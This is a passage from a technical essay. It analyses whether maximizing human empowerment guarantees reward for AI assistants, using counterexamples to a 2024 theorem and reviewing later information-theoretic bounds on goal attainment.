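In the example with two actions, the left-hand side is 0.111 nats and the right-hand side is 0.231 nats, about twice as large. For small β, the two sides always differ by a factor of about two.

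If a person's actions reveal something about what they want, the person must be doing better than chance by at least I(R; A)/β. This makes sense because a Boltzmann-rational human's actions depend on the goal only through the values of those actions. But the bound concerns information about the goal, and since empowerment is information about the future, Lemma B.1 would have to connect the two for the theorem to hold even in this weaker form.

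### Two doors that lock

Lemma B.1 depends on the chain A → R → S⁺, in which actions are linked to the future only through the reward function. But what people want influences what they do, which influences what happens, so the causal order is R → A → S⁺. For this chain, the data processing inequality limits what the future can reveal about the reward function, not how much actions affect the future. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the causal order in their own proof, since the goal affects events only through actions. They conclude that influence is an upper bound on information about the goal, whereas Lemma B.1 has the bound the other way round.

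To see what goes wrong, suppose a person stands in a hallway with two doors, each of which leads to a different room and locks permanently behind them. The hallway and the two rooms are the only states, and all three are reachable from the hallway, so the ergodicity assumption holds. The person's values for these states come from the uniform prior.

By symmetry, the person is equally likely to take either door, and that choice alone determines where they will be at every later time. As γ approaches 1, effective empowerment approaches ln 2, whose square root is 0.83. The other side of the inequality, (β/e)J, is at most β/e because J cannot exceed 1. At β = 1 that is 0.37, less than half of 0.83, so the theorem fails.

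The real gap is larger, because J is well below 1. Over a long horizon, the person picks the left room with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(D_L − D_R))), where D_L and D_R are the values of the two rooms. Averaging over the prior at β = 1 gives J = 0.37, so the right-hand side is 0.14. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the door stays locked.

The theorem may instead refer to effective empowerment computed separately for each reward function and then averaged. That average is 0.67 nats rather than 0.69, and its square root is still 0.82.

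The failure is worst for small β. A person in the hallway with β near 0 chooses between the rooms almost at random. That choice decides which room they spend the rest of their life in, so effective empowerment is still ln 2, but the right-hand side is close to zero. The theorem is supposed to hold for any β above 0, so it would require this person's reward to be many times the possible maximum.

The entropy of the person's choice has two parts, and only one of them reflects their goals:

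H(A) = I(R; A) + H(A | R)

At β = 1, the split is 0.020 nats of information about the goal and 0.673 nats of noise. Effective empowerment in the hallway counts both. If we subtract the noise, the linear bound gives a valid guarantee for any single choice:

J ≥ J_random + (I(A; S′) − H(A | R))/β

Here J_random is the reward from acting at random, and S′ is the resulting state. For the two doors, J_random is 1/3 and the guaranteed gain is 0.020, about half the actual gain of 0.040. But an assistant would need to know how noisy the person's choices are for a given goal, and it estimates effective empowerment from records of actions and states, which do not contain the goal.

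### Worlds that forget

The hallway with locking doors satisfies the ergodicity assumption as Myers and colleagues define it, which requires only that every state can be reached. But their proof also requires that a person's starting point and early actions eventually make no difference to where they are. Adding that condition would rule out the hallway, but it would also make the theorem almost useless.

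A person moves between two rooms joined by an open door, choosing at every step which room to be in next. Where they were before has no effect on the choice, and they value only the left room. Because total reward must stay between 0 and 1 over a long horizon, one step in the left room adds very little to it. At γ = 0.99, choosing left instead of right for one step adds 0.0099, so a person with β = 1 goes left 50.2% of the time.

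They also have little effective empowerment, because one action affects only the next of many steps. The information summed over time is about 0.005 nats, and its square root is 0.07. The theorem's inequality holds here, but it guarantees a reward of only 0.19, while the person would get 0.5 by tossing a coin. At γ = 0.999 the guarantee falls to 0.06.

The same happens in any finite environment where the effects of past states and actions fade under every policy. Action values differ by an amount proportional to 1 − γ, so with β fixed, the person's behaviour approaches random choice as the horizon grows. Their actions carry less and less information about the goal or the distant future. Even when we sum this information over the whole horizon, effective empowerment goes to zero. In the limit, the theorem guarantees only that reward is not negative, which was already true.

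To keep the person purposeful as the horizon grows, β would have to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which would cancel the shrinking differences in value. The guaranteed reward, (e/β)√E, would then again go to zero.

Myers and colleagues mention random resets as one way to satisfy ergodicity. If the environment occasionally restarts from a random state, each restart erases the effects of the person's earlier actions, so their long-horizon empowerment vanishes as well.

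### Adding up the information over time

The proof also has a gap between Lemma B.1 and the definition of effective empowerment. Effective empowerment is a sum over all time steps, but Lemma B.1 covers one block of actions. Myers and colleagues connect them with the chain rule for mutual information. Under that rule, the information in a block of actions equals the sum of what each action adds to the ones before it. But in their sum, each term also takes into account the states the person has seen.

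This matters when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the red door leads to the garden and the blue one to the kitchen, or the other way round. The person sees the result and then picks a door, choosing each room with equal probability. Given the coin toss, their choice determines the room, which contributes ln 2 to effective empowerment. But someone who knew only the colour of the door could not tell which room the person was in. The block of actions therefore carries no information about the outcome, and the chain-rule step would require ln 2 to be at most 0.

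The end of the proof has a smaller gap. It compares two quantities by their limits inferior as γ approaches 1, where a limit inferior is the lowest value that a quantity keeps coming close to. The theorem claims that an inequality holds for every γ close to 1, but this does not follow from the same inequality between the limits.

### Better decisions weaken the guarantee

The theorem has an odd feature that would remain even if the proof were sound. The guaranteed reward is (e/β)√E, so for a given amount of empowerment it falls as β rises. The better the person is at choosing, the less reward the theorem promises them. For the locking doors, the guarantee compares with actual reward as follows:

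| Rationality β | Guaranteed reward (e/β)√(ln 2) | Actual reward J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.26 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The guarantee in the top row is impossible because it exceeds the maximum reward of 1. The guarantee becomes true when β reaches about 4.9. From about 6.8 upward, it is below 1/3, the reward the person would get by choosing at random. The theorem is therefore both true and informative only in this narrow range, and an assistant would need to know β quite accurately to tell whether β was within it.

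This is partly because β can grow without limit, while a choice between two doors can never carry more than ln 2 nats of information. The linear bound guarantees a gain in reward of I(R; A)/β, which also goes to zero as β grows, although the person's actual gain rises to 1/6.

If an assistant adjusts to one person with a fixed β, raising E would still raise the guaranteed minimum, but the same β would not describe that person equally well at every horizon. β multiplies values in the formula for the human's choices, so it has a meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged. The theorem fixes the scale by forcing J to lie between 0 and 1 at every horizon, so each decision matters less as the horizon grows. A β that describes someone well over ten steps would therefore make them look much more careless over a thousand.

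### Two attempts to save the theorem

One might restrict the theorem to people who are trying to reach a goal. They get a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise, the episode ends when they reach it, and the assistant keeps every goal reachable. This solves the scaling problem, because J is then a probability of success, and it keeps action values from exceeding 1, as the proof requires.

It does not solve the others. Suppose the two doors lead to two rooms, both within reach and equally likely to be the goal. At β = 1, the person succeeds 73% of the time, so (β/e)J is 0.27, while √E is 0.83 as before. The inequality fails until β reaches about 2.5. At β = 5, it guarantees a success rate of only 0.45, which is lower than the 0.5 from choosing at random, while the person actually succeeds more than 99% of the time. The example that refuted Lemma B.3 was also a goal-reaching problem, with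 one good action worth 1 and one bad action worth 0. Goal-reaching is the most natural setting for the theorem, and the theorem fails there even when every assumption holds except the uniform prior over the simplex.

One could also change what J measures. Myers and colleagues call it an expected "soft" value, meaning reward plus a bonus for random behaviour, but their formulas for Q and V have no such bonus. Song and colleagues include the bonus explicitly by adding −(1/β) ln π(a | s) to J at each step. On average, this term equals the entropy of the person's choice divided by β.

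The bonus is too small if the person has nothing left to choose once the door locks. At β = 1 it raises J from 0.37 to 1.05 and the right-hand side from 0.14 to 0.39, still less than half of the required 0.83. But it can be too large if choices remain. Suppose someone locked in a room can tap either foot at every step, with no effect on anything. Each tap adds ln 2/β to J, so over a long horizon the total grows without limit, and the inequality becomes true however little the person likes the room. So with the bonus, the theorem can hold because J no longer measures how well the person's goals are met.

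### What came after the theorem

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* first appeared on 4 November 2024. Its last listed revision is from 16 January 2025, and the listing mentions no correction. Later work still relies on the result. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 paper when it describes empowerment as a proxy for the human's reward function. All five of the 2024 paper's authors also worked on this one. Song and colleagues repeat the lemmas and refer to the original for detailed proofs. They use the theorem to motivate the hypothesis that language model agents with more effective empowerment get more reward on average across many tasks.

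They then test the hypothesis by measuring both quantities, and those measurements are valid even if the theorem is false. The same is true of the simulated assistance results for ESR, the training method that Myers and colleagues introduced with the theorem. ESR rewards an assistant according to an estimate of the mutual information between the person's actions and future states, and it does not use β, the goal prior or J. The preferences of people who tried the coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues built also do not depend on Lemma B.1. But without a theorem, these experiments cannot show that empowerment would help in environments where nobody has measured it.

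The bound for a single choice, J ≥ 2^C/N with C in bits, also holds. Heitzig and Potham remark that their proof resembles a derivation in the 2024 paper, but it uses none of the three lemmas. Coin tosses raise effective empowerment in the hallway, but they cannot raise the minimum this bound guarantees, because the bound concerns potential empowerment.

An October 2026 paper with Catherine Ji as first author shares three authors with the 2024 paper. Ji and colleagues write that empowerment has no immediately obvious connection to performance on later tasks, and they call the formal relationship between the two a longstanding open problem. They cite the 2024 paper as an example of using empowerment for assistance, and they prove a different bound that uses a different prior and measure of reward.

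## A broad prior over rewards: the 2026 adaptation bound and its limits

In October 2026, Ji and colleagues proved a sound bound that covers many steps, but for a simpler situation than assistance. In their setting, a single agent prepares a set of behaviours, learns what earns reward, and then uses whichever behaviour suits. The bound requires a very broad prior over reward functions. Information is in nats throughout this section.

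### Choosing among ready-made skills

A skill is a policy the agent learned before it knows the reward. From the middle of a five-by-five grid, one skill might be to walk to the left edge and stay there, and another to walk to the right edge. Each skill z produces a distribution of future states, p(s | z), the share of discounted time the agent spends in each state s. With γ = 0.9, a skill that takes the agent to another room in one step and keeps it there has a probability of 0.1 for the starting room and 0.9 for the other.

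Adaptation means that someone draws a reward function r at random and shows it to the agent, which picks its best existing skill. On average the agent earns

J = E_r[ max_z Σ_s p(s | z) r(s) ]

This J is the agent's own reward, and it is an average over discounted time. Dividing it by 1 − γ gives the total.

The bound compares J with I(Z; S⁺), which is how much the future state S⁺ reveals about the skill when the agent picks skills at random with probabilities p(z). Ji and colleagues define potential empowerment as the maximum of I(Z; S⁺) over skills and probabilities. Unlike the fixed action sequences in the 2005 definition, a skill can react to what happens while the agent carries it out.

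### What makes a prior broad

In the theorem, the reward in each state s is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/b(s), where b is a reference distribution over states, such as the uniform distribution. Because the mean is zero, any behaviour the agent settles on before seeing the reward earns zero on average. J therefore measures only what the agent gains by responding to the reward.

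The variance has to depend on b because the same environment can be described with more or fewer states. Ji and colleagues give an example with two states and b = 1/2 for each, so each state's reward has variance 2. If a skill is in the two states for fractions p₁ and p₂ of the time, its reward has variance 2p₁² + 2p₂². If each state is then split into two equal halves, each half has b = 1/4 and variance 4, and the skill is in each half for half as long as it was in the original state. The variance of the skill's reward is still 2p₁² + 2p₂².

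If every state's reward had variance 1 instead, the split would halve the variance of the skill's expected reward, because independent rewards in the two halves partly cancel. The information would stay the same, since knowing which half the agent is in reveals nothing more about the skill. After enough splits, J would fall below any fixed multiple of the information, so no bound of this form could hold.

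Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, calls the same distribution a white noise prior. This prior is very agnostic, because the reward in one state gives no information about the reward in any other, and it can still be defined when the states form a continuum. Ollivier also considers a prior with a single random goal, which is drawn from b and given a reward of 1/b(goal), so rarer goals have larger rewards.

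The argument for a single choice already applies to that goal prior. An agent that picks its best skill for each goal gets an average reward of Σ_s max_z p(s | z), which is at least e^I, while an agent that always uses the same skill gets an average of 1. The higher reward for rare goals offsets the uneven probabilities that made the single-choice bound fail when every goal had the same reward.

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, provides some evidence that the choice among broad priors matters little. He studied how an agent should summarize reward functions so that it can respond quickly to new ones, and found that the best summary was the same for Gaussian rewards, single random goals and rewards scattered over several random states. That result assumes the agent stays close to a reference policy, and it concerns how to represent tasks, so it doesn't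 extend the new theorem to other priors.

### The bound and its proof

Theorem 4.3 states that for any set of skills and any probabilities p(z),

J ≥ I(Z; S⁺) / (c√(2π))

where c is the largest value of ln(1 + x)/√x, about 0.8. The denominator is about 2.02, so J is at least roughly half the information in nats. The theorem needs finitely many states, but it does not need a long horizon or a particular β.

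The proof goes through a measure of how far the skills are from their average. Let p̄(s) be the average of p(s | z) over skills, and let

D_z² = Σ_s (p(s | z) − p̄(s))² / b(s)

The first half of the proof shows that distance brings reward. For any reward function, the best skill earns at least as much as skill z, and at least as much as the average over skills. Both of these have mean zero over reward functions, so the mean of the larger one is half the mean absolute difference between them. That difference is Σ_s r(s)(p(s | z) − p̄(s)). It has a normal distribution with variance D_z², because each r(s) has variance 1/b(s). The mean absolute value of such a variable is D_z√(2/π), and half of that gives

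J ≥ D_z / √(2π)

This is true for every skill, so it is also true for D, the root mean square of D_z over skills.

The other half shows that information requires distance. Seeing the future state s changes the probabilities of the skills, and I(Z; S⁺) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. A standard inequality limits this divergence to ln(1 + χ²(s)), where χ²(s) is the average over skills of (p(s | z)/p̄(s) − 1)². Since ln(1 + x) ≤ c√x,

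I(Z; S⁺) ≤ c Σ_s p̄(s) √χ²(s) = c Σ_s √( E_z[(p(s | z) − p̄(s))²] )

The last sum is at most D by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since the weights b(s) add up to 1. So I ≤ cD, and combining this with J ≥ D/√(2π) gives the theorem.

The proof is correct, but the bound is often loose. Ji and colleagues tested it in an environment where each skill takes the agent to its own room for certain. If we ignore the time spent in the starting state and take b to be uniform over the rooms, the values are as follows:

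| Rooms | Information | Guaranteed J | Actual J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 4.87 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.28 | 25.1 |

The bound is also loose if the agent has little control. Suppose there are four rooms, and each skill is only 10 percentage points more likely to end in its own room than in any other. The guaranteed J is then 0.007, while the actual J is 0.21. Ji and colleagues conclude that the bound is most informative when an agent has strong control over a few distinguishable regions.

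### Why information and reward rank skills differently

Reward is linear in the fraction of time an agent spends in each state. If the agent moves a tenth of its time from a state worth 0 to a state worth 1, it gains 0.1, wherever it spends the rest. J therefore depends on the straight-line distance between the skills' distributions, once we rescale each state by b. This spread is called the Gaussian width of the set, which is how far the set extends in a random direction, averaged over directions, where each direction is a reward function.

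Information measures how well an observer could tell the skills apart. Ji and colleagues show that potential empowerment is an information radius, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a central distribution to the furthest distribution the agent can produce, with the central distribution chosen to make that divergence as small as possible. The divergence depends on ratios of probabilities. A state that only one skill can reach identifies that skill completely, regardless of the state's reward.

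Ji and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two starting states. From the first, the agent has two skills, each of which always reaches its own room. From the second, it has three skills for three rooms, and each skill reaches its own room with probability 23/30 and each of the other two with probability 7/60. The information is higher with the two reliable skills (0.693 nats versus 0.394), but J is higher with the three unreliable ones (0.95 versus 0.80).

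These numbers owe something to the prior. Ji and colleagues take b to be uniform over two rooms in one case and three in the other, so the rewards have variance 2 and 3. Two starting states in the same environment would have a common b. If every room's reward has the same standard deviation σ, the two reliable skills come out slightly ahead:

| Skills | Information | J, separate b | J, common σ |
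|---|---|---|---|
| two, reliable | 0.693 | 0.80 | 0.564σ |
| three at 77% | 0.394 | 0.95 | 0.550σ |
| three at 87% | 0.614 | 1.17 | 0.677σ |

A small change in the last row restores the conflict. If the three skills each succeed 13/15 of the time, they carry less information than the two reliable skills but earn more. With a common σ, the rankings conflict whenever the success rate is between about 78% and just under 90%. So Ji and colleagues' conclusion is right, even though their example depends on comparing two reward scales. The theorem gives a bound but not a ranking, as was also the case with noise in a single choice.

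### Rewards that vary where the skills do not

A prior can also favour some patterns of reward over others. Ji and colleagues first rescale rewards by √b, so that the broad prior has variance 1 in every direction. An uneven prior has more variance in some directions than in others. If λ is its smallest variance in any direction, their Proposition H.1 gives

J ≥ √λ × I(Z; S⁺) / (c√(2π))

For a prior that rules out even one pattern of reward, λ is 0 and the guarantee disappears.

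Proposition H.2 shows that the reward can disappear too. An agent has K skills, each of which takes it in one step to a different room, where it stays. The information is γ ln K, which grows without limit as K grows. But if the reward varies and is always the same in every room, the agent's choice of skill makes no difference, and J is 0 for every K. Ji and colleagues keep the total variance of the rescaled rewards fixed, so J does not vanish merely because the rewards become small.

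A choice among equally good rooms has no value, but information does not measure whether the rooms differ in reward. In the example with two starting states, suppose that reward varies only among the three rooms that the agent reaches unreliably. An agent that seeks potential empowerment still prefers the start with two reliable skills, even though J is 0 there.

Proposition H.1, however, assumes more than its proof requires. Variation in reward matters only in directions in which the skills differ, so the same proof works if λ is the smallest variance among those directions. The prior can therefore be narrow about anything the agent cannot influence. This weaker condition still requires some knowledge of what people care about. For example, if an agent can rearrange the pebbles on a path, the bound applies only if someone might care, to a known minimum degree, about each way the arrangements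 differ.

### A million skills within a millimetre

In a continuous space, an agent can have any number of skills with almost the same results. Ji and colleagues reuse the K-skill environment but put all K destinations inside a ball of radius ε. The information is still γ ln K, because each destination identifies its skill exactly. With a continuum of destinations, the information is infinite.

Suppose that reward is 1-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Two destinations in the ball are at most 2ε apart, so the rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. For example, with a million destinations, γ = 0.99 and a radius of one millimetre, the information is 13.7 nats. But if reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the agent can gain at most 0.002 by choosing among the million skills.

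Theorem 4.3 still holds for these million destinations and guarantees a J of about 6.8. The two results are compatible because they use different priors. Under the white noise prior, destinations a fraction of a millimetre apart have unrelated rewards, and with a million states each reward has a standard deviation of about 1,000. The property that makes the prior independent of how we divide up the states also makes it a poor description of a person who wants a cup roughly within reach.

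Noise can make information more sensitive to distance. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, point out that in a deterministic continuous environment, the information reaches γ ln K as soon as no two skills' paths share a state after the start, however close the paths are. They add a fixed amount of random noise to the agent's actions, so that nearby paths overlap and count as partly the same. The amount of noise determines which differences are too small to count. But once an observer can reliably tell two destinations apart, moving them further apart barely increases the information, even if it doubles the difference in reward.

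One could also replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, object that it ignores distances between outcomes and can be large when the outcomes hardly differ. They instead use the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, train skills with a measure of this kind. It suits smooth rewards because the Wasserstein distance between two skills' distributions equals the largest difference in expected reward between them under any 1-Lipschitz reward function. For the million destinations, this distance is at most two millimetres.

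That equality concerns the most favourable reward function, so a large distance shows only that some smooth reward separates the skills, and typical rewards may not. The Wasserstein approach also requires someone to choose how distance is measured. *Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) favours this approach but acknowledges that the choice may require strong prior knowledge. It also gives an example in which skills that are further apart are no better for adaptation, so switching to Wasserstein distance does not produce a reliable ranking either.

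### Information as a worst-case cost

An earlier result seems to give information a stronger role, because it is an equality and needs no prior at all. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent that starts with some distribution over states, ρ, and then faces the worst possible reward function. The agent may change its distribution to any achievable ρ*. It pays its regret, which is how far its reward falls short of the best achievable, plus KL(ρ*, ρ) for the change. They proved that

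min_ρ max_r (cost of adapting from ρ to r) = max I(S; Z)

The best starting distribution is the average over the skills that maximize the information.

The paper's proof derives the agent's response without requiring ρ* to be achievable, but a shorter argument that includes this requirement gives the same answer. The agent can always switch to the best achievable distribution, ρ⁺, which leaves no regret, so the sum of its regret and its KL divergence from ρ need not exceed KL(ρ⁺, ρ). An adversary can force the sum to be at least this large by choosing r = ln(ρ⁺/ρ). The sum is then KL(ρ⁺, ρ) + KL(ρ*, ρ⁺), which is smallest when ρ* = ρ⁺. The worst-case sum is therefore the divergence from ρ to the furthest achievable distribution, and choosing ρ to minimize it gives the information radius.

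In this theorem, more information means a higher cost. An agent with only one achievable distribution has zero information and zero cost, because it never falls short of the best it could do, while an agent with more achievable distributions has more to adapt to. The theorem supports using information-maximizing skills to prepare for an unknown task in a given situation, but not moving to a situation with more empowerment, since regret compares the agent only with what is achievable where it is. The J in the 2026 theorem measures reward itself rather than regret, so it can show the benefit of being able to reach more.

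Eysenbach and colleagues also found that the skills can miss policies that are optimal for some reward. Every skill that maximizes information is optimal for some reward function, but except in special cases there are at most as many distinct skills as states. The number of policies optimal for some reward can be as large as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, that is up to 1,048,576 policies and at most ten skills. An agent that only picks from its skills, as in Theorem 4.3, may therefore do much worse than one that works out a new policy.

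Eysenbach and colleagues call their own model of adaptation idealized, because the agent changes its distribution over states directly and does not have to learn which actions would produce the change. Yang and colleagues object that the agent starts from the average of all its skills, whereas practical methods start from a single skill. They show that two sets of skills can both maximize information even though one contains two nearly identical skills, which makes it a worse starting point for some tasks. This objection does not apply to the 2026 theorem, because there the agent chooses a single skill, and the bound holds for both sets.

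### Adding a human and an assistant

Theorem 4.3 has only one agent, but we can apply it to a human if we fix the assistant's policy in advance and treat the assistant as part of the human's environment. The assistant may respond to what the human does, but it must have no other access to the human's reward. If the assistant learns, its memory must count as part of the state. The skills are then the human's policies. A human who can devise a new policy for each reward does at least as well as one who picks from a fixed set, so the guarantee still holds.

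The human must also know their reward and choose the best skill for it. In the hallway with two locking doors, the choice of door carries ln 2 nats over a long horizon. With three states and a uniform b, a person who picks the better room earns 0.98 on average under the theorem's prior, and the guarantee is 0.34. A person who tosses a coin earns 0, although their choice carries the same information. The theorem thus concerns the reward available to the person, and a further argument would be needed to show how much of it a Boltzmann-rational human collects.

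Another gap is that the assistant does not observe which skill a person has in mind. This is not a problem for a single decision, because "take this action, then carry on as usual" counts as a skill. The information between one action and the future state therefore gives a valid guarantee for a person who makes that decision well. But ESR adds up this information over many decisions, and the theorem does not cover the sum because its agent chooses only once.

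We must also compare assistant policies under the same prior, with the same b. Otherwise a policy could look better only because it makes the rewards more variable, as in the comparison of two rooms with three. Even with the same prior, an assistant that maximized information would offer a person two reliable rooms rather than three that are each 87% reliable, and the person would lose a sixth of their average reward.

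Ollivier proves that an agent preparing for unknown tasks can directly optimize its expected reward under white noise and several other broad priors, without using information as a substitute. If we accept the theorem's prior, an assistant could do something similar by estimating how much reward a person could get under each of the assistant's policies, averaged over that prior. It would need a model of how the person acts once they know their reward, but it would no longer risk choosing the two reliable rooms.

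## Why reaching goals requires influence, but influence does not ensure reaching goals

An assistant that raises empowerment needs a guarantee that more influence brings more reward. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved a result in the opposite direction, that a person who can reach whichever goal they have must also have influence. The theorem holds over many steps and for people who make mistakes, and its proof is sound. Information is in bits throughout this section.

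The theorem concerns a window of T steps, during which a person pursues one of N equally likely goals. The assistant doesn't know the goal, and its policy depends only on the current state. No course of events satisfies two goals. If the goals are rooms, for instance, only the first room the person enters counts. Goal revelation is how much someone who watched everything would learn about what the person wanted. The theorem puts four quantities in order:

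minimum implied by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information that actual behaviour passes to events ≤ potential empowerment

### Guessing the goal from the outcome

If a person gets a reward of 1 for reaching their goal, with no discount for delay, then J is their average chance of success. An observer who guesses that the person's goal was whatever they achieved will be right at least that often.

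Fano's inequality converts this success rate into a limit on the observer's remaining uncertainty. Whether the guess is right is uncertain by h(J) bits, where h(J) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability J. If the guess is wrong, which has probability 1 − J, the goal is one of N − 1 others, and that adds at most log₂(N − 1) bits. The observer started with log₂ N bits of uncertainty, so

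goal revelation ≥ log₂ N − h(J) − (1 − J) log₂(N − 1)

The right-hand side rises with J from the chance level, 1/N, upward. Below that level, the theorem sets the minimum to zero.

For the four doors that each lead to the correct room out of four 60% of the time, the minimum is 2 − 0.97 − 0.63 = 0.40 bits. This equals the doors' potential empowerment, so all four quantities in the chain are equal. The misses are spread evenly over the other rooms, which is the worst case that Fano's inequality allows for. Reliable access to only two of the four rooms gives a minimum of 0.21 bits, although potential empowerment is 1 bit. The minimum therefore ranks the two sets of doors in the same order as reward does, while potential empowerment reverses that order. The published version of the minimum uses individual power instead of J. This gives the same numbers if ζ = 1 and there is no discount, and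 the same or lower numbers otherwise.

### The goal acts only through actions

A person's goal affects the world only through their actions, so events should carry no more information about the goal than the actions transmit to them. Proving this takes care because people also react to events. Suppose a lamp turns red or blue at random every minute, and a person then presses the button of that colour. The presses match the colours, so the mutual information between them is high even though the buttons do nothing.

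Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, does not have this problem. At each step, it counts only what the person's actions so far add to our knowledge of the next state, beyond what earlier states already show:

I(A → events) = I(A₁; S₁ | S₀) + I(A₁, A₂; S₂ | S₀, S₁) + …

Every term is zero for the lamp. *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback* shows that directed information never exceeds ordinary mutual information, and that the two are equal only if there is no feedback. A single choice involves no feedback, so directed information then equals effective empowerment.

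Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the directed information from a person's behaviour is the sum of goal revelation and influence that the goal does not explain, such as the influence of slips, experiments and coin tosses. In the earlier example, a person with β = 1 chooses between two reliable doors. Their choice passes 1 bit to events, but only 0.16 bits of it reveal the goal. Someone who always picks the right door has the same total influence, but all of it reveals the goal, and they succeed 27 percentage points more often.

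### From actual behaviour to the best possible

The last inequality holds because potential empowerment is a maximum over all ways of behaving, including the person's actual behaviour averaged over their possible goals. This argument requires a definition of potential empowerment that lets actions respond to events. *A Coding Theorem for a Class of Stationary Channels with Feedback* (Kim, 2018) shows that this kind of maximum gives the capacity of a class of noisy channels whose sender sees each output before choosing the next input.

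Under the 2005 definition, which fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, the theorem would be false. In the earlier example, a coin toss decides which door leads to which room. A person who sees the result before choosing can always get the room they want, but actions fixed before the toss have no influence on the room, so potential empowerment in the 2005 sense is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow the person to react, and they count the whole course of events rather than only the final state. Both changes can only increase the measure.

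### A ceiling on reward

Since the minimum rises with J and cannot exceed potential empowerment, the chain sets a maximum on J for any given amount of empowerment. For a single choice among four equally likely outcomes, we can combine this maximum with the earlier result that J ≥ 2^C/N, where C is potential empowerment:

| Potential empowerment | Lowest possible reward | Highest possible reward |
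|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 bits | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 1 bit | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 2 bits | 1 | 1 |

The lower limit requires a person who makes a single choice, always picks the best action, and could want any of the outcomes. The upper limit holds without these assumptions, so it also applies over many steps, to people who make mistakes, and when most outcomes are of no interest to anyone.

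An assistant that maximizes empowerment needs the lower limit on reward, because raising the upper limit only makes more reward possible. The upper limit is better suited to detecting harm. If someone has four equally likely goals and a system has reduced their potential empowerment to 0.40 bits, they will succeed at most 60% of the time, however skilled they are.

Even the claim that success requires influence depends on the goals competing with each other. If one course of events satisfies everybody, nobody needs any influence to be satisfied. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have a second theorem for goals that can be satisfied together. It compares the rate at which people reach the goal they pursue, P, with the rate at which they would reach a randomly chosen goal, Q:

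goal revelation ≥ P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − Q))

Suppose there are ten goals, and events satisfy two of them on average, so Q = 0.2. If people reach their own goal 90% of the time (P = 0.9), goal revelation is at least 1.65 bits. If events always satisfy all ten goals, the minimum is zero. The minimum is also positive when people do worse than chance (P < Q), so a high value is a good sign only if P exceeds Q.

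The paper proposes calculating this minimum from the logs of a deployed AI system to monitor how much power its users retain. It advises against training the system on the minimum, because rewarding a system for scoring well on a measure makes that measure unreliable. But the calculation requires knowing which goal each user pursued and whether they reached it. Anyone with those records can already work out the success rate, so the minimum is useful for tracking influence but adds no information about reward.

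### Seven switches and four rooms

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an environment to show that empowerment can be high while reward is zero. A person stands in a hub connected to four rooms and wants to enter one of them. A toggle board next to the person has seven switches that affect nothing else. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. The assistant can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both.

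If the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each of the three steps. These eight distinguishable actions give 8³ = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits of potential empowerment. If the doors work, the person can enter one of the four rooms at one of the three steps, or never enter a room. This gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible courses of events, or 3.70 bits.

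| What the assistant enables | Potential empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

An assistant that maximizes potential empowerment therefore locks the person out of every room they might want. A longer horizon makes this worse, because each extra step adds 3 bits with the switches but only one more possible entry time with the doors. Over ten steps, the switches give 30 bits and the doors give 5.36.

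Part of the difference comes from counting the whole sequence of events. If we count only the final state, as the 2005 definition does, the doors give 2.32 bits over three steps and the switches give 6 bits, because the board can end up in 64 configurations. The assistant still chooses the switches, but the gap stops growing after seven steps, when the person can reach all 128 configurations.

The bound J ≥ 2^C/N fails here, since 2⁹/4 is 128 and J cannot exceed 1. Its proof assumes that every outcome is a possible goal, but nobody in this example wants a particular configuration of switches. Ji and colleagues' bound does not apply either, because its broad prior assigns some value to every state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues think the example reflects a common situation, since people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle lies. In most environments, there are far more things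 to influence than goals.

Effective empowerment, the influence of a person's actual behaviour on events, avoids the mistake if the person keeps trying the locked doors. Their behaviour then has no influence, compared with 2 bits when the doors work. But the person may instead give up and flip a random switch at each step. That behaviour has 3 log₂ 7 = 8.42 bits of influence, so an assistant that maximizes effective empowerment would keep the doors locked.

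One solution is to count only influence over things that goals are about. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* for agents whose goals concern only part of the state, such as their location but not their speed. If we count only influence over the person's location, the switches give 0 bits and the assistant opens the doors. The assistant would have to know in advance that people care about rooms and not switches, but it would not need to know which room the person wants.

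### A machine with its wires swapped

The other failure occurs between goal revelation and attainment. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee, and the person presses the button for the drink they want. The machine delivers that drink 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. An observer who sees what comes out learns the person's goal whenever a drink appears and learns nothing when none does, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

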